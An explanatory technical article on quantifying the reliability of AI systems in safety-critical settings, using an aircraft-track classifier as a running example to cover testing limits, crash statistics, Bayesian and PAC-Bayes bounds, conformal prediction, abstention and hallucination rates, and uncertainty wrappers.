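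### Why testing cannot reach aviation's targets

A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

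By the rule of three, supporting that target takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand test aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

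One shortcut that Butler and Finelli examined is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults are found early, so the remaining ones are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also make things worse, which is a particular worry with neural networks because retraining can change every weight.

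Another shortcut is redundancy. If two networks each mislabel 0.4% of tracks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.0016%. But their errors may not be independent, since both may well mislabel a track distorted by heavy rain. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the failure rates aviation requires.

They found one exception, for systems that make few decisions in use but can make them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years. The aircraft network can process recorded tracks far faster than aircraft fly, but someone still has to collect enough different tracks and establish what each aircraft was.

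Testing is still useful for less demanding claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some meaningful cases, though probably not all. Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, adds that engineers who merely follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

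### What driverless cars have shown

Road vehicles are easier to assess because people crash fairly often and a fleet can cover millions of miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its record with an estimate of how human drivers would have done in the same places. For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, the estimate is 0.21 per million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no such crash in about 14 million miles would have shown that it does better than human drivers. It would need to drive farther to show this for rarer crashes. If people had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the fleet would need 300 million miles without one.

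Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes in 271.3 million miles, where the benchmark predicts about 58. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human figure, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, which is above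 the local benchmark of 0.22.

Waymo counts its crashes using reports required by a federal order, regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. It doesn't correct for underreporting of crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes those two comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

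The comparison still does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cities get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars use only urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive person could be smaller. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough through a separate assessment before it releases new software, and does not treat this comparison as proof.

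An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States supports the general finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for people. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they kept 22% of the 736 they considered, which involved several companies' vehicles. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

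### When most alarms are false

An error rate does not tell an operator how far to trust a particular alarm. Suppose that one track in 1,000 belongs to a hostile aircraft. An alarm detects 99% of hostile aircraft and also goes off for 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 tracks:

- 100 are hostile, and the alarm goes off for 99 of them
- 99,900 are not hostile, and the alarm goes off for 999 of them

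The operator hears 1,098 alarms, of which only 99 (9%) are right, even though the alarm is correct on 99% of all tracks. A program that never raised an alarm would miss every attack and still be correct on 99.9% of tracks.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common hostile aircraft are. If a war made one track in ten hostile, the same alarm would be right 92% of the time. Nobody can learn the proportion of hostile tracks by testing the network, so developers should report missed detections and false alarms separately and let users combine them with their own estimate of that proportion.

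Developers need separate evidence for each rate. To show that the alarm detects at least 99% of hostile aircraft, they must test it on 299 hostile tracks without a miss. If they recorded whatever flew past, they would have to collect about 300,000 tracks to get 299 hostile ones.

### Getting more from the same evidence

Developers can avoid that by collecting hostile tracks on purpose, for example from military exercises. Hostile aircraft then make up a far larger share of the test set than of real traffic, so developers have to weight the results by how likely each kind of input is in use. Engineers call a description of these likelihoods an operational profile. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines the error rate as the total probability, under this profile, of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

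The aircraft network made errors on 0.1% of tracks in clear daylight and 1% at night or in rain, for an average of 0.4% over the test set. If half of the tracks in real use came at night or in rain, the expected rate would be 0.55%. This correction requires no new tests, but it requires a forecast of how people will use the system, and an enemy may make that forecast wrong by choosing to attack at night or in rain.

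Evidence from before the test can also reduce the number of tracks needed. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states how plausible each error rate seemed beforehand, then uses the test results to revise that judgement. The initial judgement, called a prior, matters a great deal when failures are rare, but an assessor can seldom justify a complete one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses this with a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the error rate is at most 0.01%", and the method calculates the result for the least favourable prior that fits it.

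Suppose this assessor wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 0.1%. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.1%. After n tests without an error, the assessor's confidence is

- (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after 830 tests, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three, but an assessor who was initially only 50% sure would need about 3,270. The 95% here is a degree of belief, which differs from a confidence level, and it will be too high if the initial judgement was too generous.

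Zhao and colleagues, two of whom worked at Dstl, built a safety argument for neural networks on this method. Evidence from development supplies the initial confidence, and a record of operation without failures adds to it. Formal verification is one possible source of the initial confidence. Suppose a verifier proves that the network's label never changes within a certain distance of each known input. If all inputs are equally likely, the share of the input space outside these verified regions is an upper limit on the error rate. This assumes that the verifier is sound and that all inputs within a region have the same correct label. The assessor's doubts about these assumptions lower the initial confidence.

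Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single input, where a few regions can cover most of the range. Covering most of the space is much harder with more inputs. If a network has ten inputs and a region spans a tenth of the range of each, the region covers only one ten-billionth of the space. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to quantify the initial confidence.

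The calculation also assumes that the network and its operational profile stay the same, and the researchers call changes in the profile a major challenge. They suggest that a system with too little evidence could enter service under restrictions, which its operators would relax as they gathered more evidence.

### Bounds from the training data

The limits described so far rely on examples that developers keep out of training. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the error rate on new cases, using the errors on the training examples themselves. A flexible network can make few errors on those examples by memorising them, so the theorem adds a penalty for flexibility.

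The classical measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases, d, for which a family of programs can produce every possible combination of labels. Take the rule "label a track military if its speed is above some threshold". By moving the threshold, a designer can give a single track either label. With two tracks at different speeds, though, no threshold makes the slower one military and the faster one civil, so d is 1. A standard version of the bound, which holds with 95% probability for n training examples, is

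- error rate ≤ training error rate + √((d × (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln 80) / n).

With 3,000 examples, the penalty for the speed rule is about seven percentage points. If the VC dimension d is also 3,000, the penalty is 130 points, and large networks have VC dimensions far higher than that. Researchers call a bound above 100% vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that classical bounds are often vacuous for modern networks, as are the bounds from many standard uses of a newer approach called PAC-Bayes, and attributes this largely to the networks' very large number of parameters.

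PAC-Bayes bounds consider the particular network that training produced, instead of every network it might have produced. Before seeing the data, researchers assign a probability to each possible network. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, the penalty then depends on how much probability the trained network received, and the training method itself doesn't matter. A common choice is to give more probability to networks that have short descriptions. In a simple version, a network that takes L bits to describe has a penalty of

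- √((L × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)).

A network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each takes 416,000 bits to store. With a million training tracks, the penalty is 38 percentage points. If developers could compress the network to 10,000 bits, the penalty would fall to about six points, although the compressed network might make more errors on the training data. The separate test of 3,000 tracks gives a much tighter limit, only a quarter of a percentage point above the observed rate.

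Better compression has produced useful bounds for much larger models. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtained bounds that became tighter as language models grew, with the models all trained on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applied a tighter formula to language models that assess other systems' answers. Its bound needs no separate test data but assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training examples, so it gives no guarantee under distribution shift.

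### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Some outputs would be so harmful that developers want to know their probability even if no test of practical size would produce one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate such probabilities on three small language models, which predict the next token in a text, and eight kinds of randomly generated input. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 tokens that the model produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They established the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

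The more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Suppose the aircraft network fails mainly on low-flying aircraft in heavy rain, and such tracks make up one in 100,000. Developers test 5,000 of them and find 50 errors, a rate of 1%. These tracks therefore add one error per ten million tracks to the overall rate. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million tracks to find one such error. However, developers have to know which inputs are likely to cause errors, and if they find no errors, the estimate is zero.

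Wu and Hilton's other approach avoids the search by extrapolating from the numbers inside the network. One version splits the values near the network's output into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 real runs yield a million artificial ones. It assumes the two parts are independent, which may be false. This approach did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still think it is worth pursuing, because in some systems no search could find an input that causes the output, even though the output's probability is easy to estimate.

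*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if an output requires passing six thresholds in turn, and one in ten of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the output's probability is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of three small models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor might reasonably prefer.

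These methods produce estimates rather than upper limits with a confidence level, and both studies considered only single tokens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the much larger number a model will receive in use. Its forecasts could extend to billions of queries, provided that future queries resemble the test queries.

### General-purpose models

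A developer who wants an error rate for a general-purpose model has to decide which questions to count, since users may ask it about anything. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding work on this problem. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), sets out the hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. Research teams are to predict performance on specific problems and then on classes of problems, and finally to identify which model design suits a given class. The programme has two phases of 18 months each.

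For specific problems, the target is to predict a model's accuracy to within 5% of the measured value. This is a loose standard for a very reliable model. If a model is right 99% of the time, a prediction of 95% would meet the target, but it would imply an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 1%.

Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract to test the other teams' predictions on full-scale models. Its progress report, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), describes the testing software and a workshop paper on how to record the claims and constraints behind an evaluation. The report does not cover how accurate any team's predictions were.

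One of the programme's concerns is that a test score may not carry over to slightly different questions. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* web page, there is no reason to expect a model to give the same answer when someone rewords a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such changes matter for 18 recent models. Its 544 questions are ones most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and they come in families of four closely related versions.

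The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, the same models averaged 86%. Some of that drop comes from repetition alone, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

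These scores do not measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The exam therefore contains more hard cases than a random sample of easy questions would. To estimate the error rate for a particular use, a developer would still need a sample of the questions its users ask.

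## Attaching limits to individual decisions

The operator can't tell from the aircraft network's average error rate of 0.4% which tracks to doubt. The simplest guide to a single track is the softmax score the network assigns to each label.

### Calibrated scores

A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Developers check this on labelled cases kept out of training. They sort the answers into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

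Suppose the aircraft network gave scores above 0.95 on 2,960 of its 3,000 test tracks. Those scores average 0.999, and the network was right on 99.9% of those tracks. The other 40 scores average 0.81, but the network was right on only 30 of those tracks, or 75%. The expected calibration error is only about 0.1 percentage points, even though the scores are six points too high on the doubtful tracks, where the operator most needs them to be accurate.

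*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that neural networks are systematically overconfident and that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated on inputs unlike their training data.

Temperature scaling removes much of the overconfidence by dividing the network's raw outputs by a single number, T, before applying softmax. Raw outputs of 2 for "military" and 0 for "civil" normally give "military" a score of 0.88. If T is 2, they become 1 and 0, and the score drops to 0.73. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable overall on held-out cases. The ranking of the labels never changes, so temperature scaling doesn't correct any errors. It also applies the same T to every track, so it can't fix scores that are too high in rain and too low in daylight.

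Even perfect calibration guarantees little about a particular track. If 90% of aircraft are civil, a program that labels every track "civil" with a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration on past cases also gives no mathematical guarantee about new ones. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of object detectors' scores, which often overstate or understate the true uncertainty.

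### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns scores into prediction sets and does come with a theorem. It works with any network, calibrated or not. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, calculate a "misfit", which measures how badly the true label fits the network's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the score of the true label.
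3. Choose α, the share of sets that may miss the right answer. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, return every label whose misfit is no larger than the threshold.

With 500 held-out tracks and an α of 0.05, 501 × 0.95 is 475.95, which rounds up to 476, so the threshold is the 476th smallest misfit. If that misfit is 0.01, a label enters the set only if its score is at least 0.99. A track with a score of 0.995 for "civil" gets the set "civil". A track with 0.88 for "military" and 0.12 for "civil" gets an empty set, because neither label reaches 0.99.

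Empty sets appear here because the procedure is allowed to miss 5% of the time, while the network is wrong on only 0.4% of tracks. To get sets that hold both labels, developers have to set the allowed miss rate below the network's error rate. They could use all 3,000 test tracks and set α to 0.002, which makes the threshold the 2,995th misfit. Only five misfits can be larger, and the network made 12 errors, so the threshold is the misfit of a track the network got wrong. If that misfit is 0.8, any label with a score of at least 0.2 enters the set, and a track gets both labels if neither scores above 0.8.

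A set with both labels means "refer to the operator". If 20 of the 3,000 tracks get such a set, and these include seven of the 12 errors, the network still gives only the wrong label for the other five.

The theorem states that the set for a new case contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that their joint probability stays the same if they come in a different order (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*). Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The network doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor one gives larger sets.

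The proof starts by ranking the misfit of the new track's true label among the 500 held-out misfits. Because the tracks are exchangeable, this misfit is equally likely to land in any of the 501 positions. The set contains the true label exactly when the misfit lands in one of the first 476, which has probability 476/501, or 95.01%. Ties can only raise this probability.

The 95% is an average over random draws of both the held-out tracks and the new track. Once developers have set a threshold using 500 particular held-out tracks, the long-run share of sets that contain the right answer, called the coverage, will typically be between 93% and 97%. Using more held-out tracks narrows that range.

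### Limiting other kinds of loss

A detector that searches an image for aircraft can find some and miss others, so "right" and "wrong" describe its output poorly. Conformal risk control lets the user define a loss for each image, such as the share of aircraft that the detector missed. The detector also needs a setting, λ, that makes it more cautious, for example by reporting fainter objects. The loss must never rise as λ rises. If B is the largest possible loss, developers choose the smallest λ for which

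- (total loss on the n held-out images + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α, if the images are exchangeable. The added B allows for the worst result on the new image. With 500 images, a B of 1 and an α of 0.05, the held-out losses can total at most 24.05, an average of 4.8% per image. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when a set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. At most 24 of the 500 sets may then miss, so the cutoff is again the 476th misfit.

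*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies these methods to railway signals. A railway would have to choose the loss carefully, because an average loss of 5% can mean that the detector finds every signal in 19 images and none in the twentieth.

### Drawing a box around a runway

Zouzou and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, studied a camera system for landing aircraft. The system draws a box around the runway, crops the image to the box, finds the runway's corners and works out the aircraft's position from them. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the later steps can fail.

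The researchers trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, on 11,546 synthetic images and tested them on 2,315 images, some of them real. The detectors scored 97% and 98% on a standard measure of how well their boxes overlap the runway. When only boxes that also contained the whole runway counted, the scores fell to about 1%.

The researchers used conformal prediction to decide how much to enlarge the boxes. For each of the four sides, they measured how far the predicted box fell short of the true runway on held-out images, then moved that side outwards by a threshold calculated from these shortfalls. They set α to 0.3 and allowed each side a quarter of it, so that the chance of any side falling short stayed below 30%. The measured coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%, depending on the detector and the way of enlarging the box, compared with a target of 70%. Zouzou and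 colleagues attributed the excess to splitting α between the sides, which is cautious. The sides moved by 7 to 12 pixels on average, and the scores on the stricter measure rose to between 53% and 57%.

The theorem held in this test, but about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway. Coverage of 99.9% would require larger boxes and more data. Each side could miss only 0.025% of the time, and a finite threshold would need at least 3,999 held-out images, more than the entire test set. Zouzou and colleagues warn that the guarantee relies on the held-out images matching the conditions in use.

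### When to refer a case to a person

Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, is the best way to decide when to abstain if the penalties for mistakes and referrals are known. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and d for a referral. If the probability that the label is right is p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p. The network should therefore answer when 1 − p is below d and refer the track otherwise. If the penalty for a wrong label is 20 times that for a referral, d is 0.05 and the network should answer only when p is above 0.95.

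The rule depends on accurate probabilities, so an overconfident network will answer too often. It also gives every referral the same penalty, but an operator who already has ten tracks to check will have less time for the eleventh.

Developers who can't agree on the costs can plot the error rate against the share of cases that the network answers. For the aircraft network, four points on that curve might be:

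| Network answers if its score is above | Tracks answered | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 3,000 | 12 | 0.40% |
| 0.80 | 2,980 | 5 | 0.17% |
| 0.95 | 2,960 | 2 | 0.07% |
| 0.99 | 2,850 | 1 | 0.04% |

The first 20 referrals remove seven errors, while the last 110 remove only one. If the curve fell slowly from the start, the scores would be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, and referring more tracks would mostly waste the operator's time. The benefit also depends on the operator judging the referred tracks better than the network does, which only experiments with people can establish.

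Selective classification adds a statistical guarantee to a point on the curve. With a minimum score of 0.95, the network made two errors on 2,960 answered tracks, so the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of 0.21% at 95% confidence. That limit is too low if developers chose this row after comparing all four on the same data, because any row could have done well by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% risk equally among the four rows and calculates each limit at 98.75% confidence, which raises the limit for the 0.95 row to 0.27%.

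Unlike conformal coverage, this guarantee applies specifically to the answers that the network gives alone. Suppose 95% of prediction sets contain the right label, but half of all sets contain both possible labels and so are always right. All the errors are then in the other half, where the network is wrong 10% of the time. An operator who sees "95%" on the equipment could easily mistake it for the accuracy of the single labels.

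### How often language models guess

Language models can abstain by replying that they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of how well they do this for Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. Its questions have short, exact answers and cover subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

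- wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers, so it gives the share of a model's failures in which the model guessed wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer.

The current version of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so Artificial Analysis (2026) treats it as a new version of the dataset, and older rates are not directly comparable. The lowest three rates on a leaderboard from around the start of November come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the two for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

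| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Knowing more facts doesn't make a model better at declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 70% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, a proportion called the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. On this test, Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half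 as much harm as a right one does good.

The net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. By Chow's reasoning, a model therefore raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That is a low threshold for medicine or air defence, but it is stricter than a test that counts only right answers, where any guess is worth making. Jackson and colleagues cite researchers who blame such tests for encouraging models to guess.

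Declining too often is also a problem. On a different test, *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models that each answered 38.8% of questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B declined about 31% of the questions and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma-2-9B declined under 3% and was wrong on 58.7%. Three other models declined about half the questions or more. A model that declined everything would have a hallucination rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues calculate that it would have ranked fourth by net score among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

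Models can improve at this. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor, and a modest rise in accuracy. These figures describe how models respond to an instruction to be careful. Unlike a threshold chosen by selective classification, the instruction doesn't limit the error rate among the questions a model still answers.

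### An average over all cases

Conformal coverage is also an average over cases. Suppose one track in ten belongs to a low-flying aircraft. If the sets contain the right label for 97% of the other tracks but only 77% of the low-flying ones, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. The theorem holds, but the sets miss the right label for 23% of low-flying tracks, so the defence is much weaker against an enemy who flies low than one would expect from the overall figure.

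Cairoli and colleagues describe the same problem for a car approaching a junction. The car may turn left, turn right or go straight, and only going straight breaks a safety rule. If a monitor predicts how well the car will follow the rule without separating these options, it has to give one wide range that covers both safe and unsafe outcomes. Its coverage can also be good on average, because it predicts common manoeuvres well, but poor for a rare one.

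The operator would prefer a guarantee for the track on the screen, so that the set includes the right answer at least 95% of the time whatever the track's exact speed, height and appearance. Mathematicians have proved that when inputs vary continuously, no procedure can guarantee this for every possible population of tracks unless its sets are nearly useless.

Suppose the network confidently labels an airliner's track "civil". Imagine a second world, identical except that every aircraft whose measurements fall in a tiny range around that track is military. If the range is small enough, 500 held-out tracks will almost never include one from inside it. The data then look the same in both worlds, so the procedure must return the same sets. To meet its guarantee in both, it must include "civil" at least 95% of the time and "military" at least 95% of the time, so it returns both labels at least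 90% of the time. The same argument applies to nearly every other track.

### Partial remedies

Developers can get a guarantee for each of several named groups by calculating a separate threshold for each. With the single threshold for the aircraft network, five errors were not referred. If all five happened at night or in rain, the miss rate on the 1,000 tracks from those conditions was 0.5%, well above the intended 0.2%. A separate threshold for night and rain would be the 999th of the 1,000 misfits, so at most one error could go unreferred, but there would be more referrals in those conditions.

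This remedy requires that the system can identify which group a new track belongs to and that tracks are exchangeable within each group. Each group also needs enough held-out cases, at least 499 for a miss rate of 0.2%. The remedy does not reveal weaknesses in groups that nobody has defined.

Groups can also be the possible labels. If 3% of aircraft are military, a procedure could miss them all and still reach 97% coverage. Calculating one threshold from military tracks and another from civil ones prevents this. The system tests each candidate label against that label's own threshold, so it doesn't need to know the true label of a new track. Cairoli and colleagues used this approach for the different manoeuvres. In four simulated case studies, including a crossroads with several vehicles, it gave much narrower ranges than a method that ignored the manoeuvre.

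**Weighting** deals with a known change in the mix of cases, as it does for error rates. If a third of the test tracks come from night or rain, but half of the tracks in use will, developers give each night or rain test track a weight of 1.5 and each of the rest a weight of 0.75 when they calculate the threshold. Weighting works only if the relation between a track's measurements and its correct label stays the same, and it can't make up for a kind of aircraft that is absent from the held-out data.

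Online updating drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the procedure after each result. If αₜ is the setting for case t, the next setting is

- αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of the steps. With a target α of 0.05 and a γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over 10,000 cases, the share of misses will be within about one percentage point of 5%, however the data change.

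The procedure must be given the right answer soon after each decision, but in air defence that answer may come hours later or never. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so it can hold despite a cluster of misses during the first raid, as long as the later sets are large enough to compensate.

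## Error limits tied to operating conditions, and the fallback outside them

The aircraft network made errors ten times as often at night or in rain as in clear daylight, but its pooled error limit of 0.65% doesn't show this difference. If its true error rates matched its test rates, its overall error rate would exceed the limit whenever more than 61% of tracks came at night or in rain. Separate limits avoid this problem, but developers then have to state which conditions each limit covers and what the system does in all other conditions.

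### The written list of conditions

An operational design domain is a list of the conditions in which people may use a system. For a driverless car, it usually names types of road, speeds and kinds of weather. For the aircraft network, it might read:

- distance to the aircraft: up to 40 kilometres
- height of the aircraft: at least 300 metres
- rain: up to 10 millimetres an hour
- sensors: radar and camera both working

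Instruments can check each of these entries, but could not check one like "good visibility". *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes one way to draw up such a list. Engineers trace possible accidents back to measurable causes, such as fog, low light or a wet surface, and set a boundary for each. During operation, the system measures these conditions and keeps recalculating how much confidence is justified in its safety argument.

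The list excludes some conditions but treats the rest, including daylight and night, alike.

### A limit for each branch of a tree

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed a way to vary the limit within the list. An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a network and estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, without using anything from inside the network. As Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, explain, it works like this:

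1. Developers list measurable factors that could affect the network, such as rain, darkness or distance.
2. An algorithm arranges the factors into a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is it raining?", and picks the questions that best separate right answers from wrong ones.
3. Developers sort fresh labelled cases with the tree, count the errors in each final branch and calculate an upper limit on that branch's error rate.
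4. In use, the wrapper measures the factors, follows the questions to a branch and attaches the branch's limit to the network's answer. It also checks whether the system is still within its operational design domain.

For the aircraft network, a tree with a single question gives these limits:

| Branch | Errors | Tracks | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit if both branches must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
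| Clear daylight | 2 | 2,000 | 0.31% | 0.36% |
| Night or rain | 10 | 1,000 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| All tracks | 12 | 3,000 | 0.65% | |

The last column calculates each limit at 97.5% confidence, which divides the 5% risk between the two. Developers divide the risk the same way when they choose among several minimum scores. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) applies this correction to many more claims, with a separate range for each combination of true situation and network output. The correction is valid however the claims depend on each other, but it can make the limits wider than necessary.

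More questions make the branches more specific but leave less data in each. If developers divided the 1,000 night-or-rain tracks into four branches of 250, there would be five branches in total, and each limit would need 99% confidence. Even a branch of 250 tracks with no errors would then get a limit of 1.8%, no better than the undivided branch got with ten errors. Developers also have to choose the questions before they see the cases that set the limits. If they split the tracks by "night or rain" because they had noticed ten errors there, the daylight limit could be too low.

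*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests a wrapper on a network that recognises German traffic signs. The researchers digitally added rain, darkness, dirt on the lens and six other problems to the photographs, in combinations based on historical weather data. The network misread 7.89% of the images. Because a car photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches, the researchers took a vote among the network's readings of successive images, and by the tenth image the vote was wrong 3.69% of the time. For 65.9% of the cases, the wrapper could limit the chance of a wrong vote to 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

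A limit that low needs a branch of at least 956 cases, even if none of them is an error. The researchers allowed branches with as few as 200 cases, and at that size the limit cannot fall below 3.4%.

Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images would give lower figures, but Groß and colleagues found this method highly overconfident, because fog or dirt that spoils one image usually spoils the next. Strong dependence between images may also weaken their own 99.9% figure, because the images used to set the limits came from 392 series of photographs, each reused in 28 simulated settings. The limits held on the test images, but the researchers had made those images the same way.

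Trees also have abrupt edges, so a pedestrian 14.9 metres away may fall into one branch and one 15.1 metres away into another with a much higher limit. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing the edges. All five worked, but they needed more computation, were harder for people to follow, and worsened some measures of the estimates' quality. The plain tree could be the better choice for someone who may have to explain a decision later.

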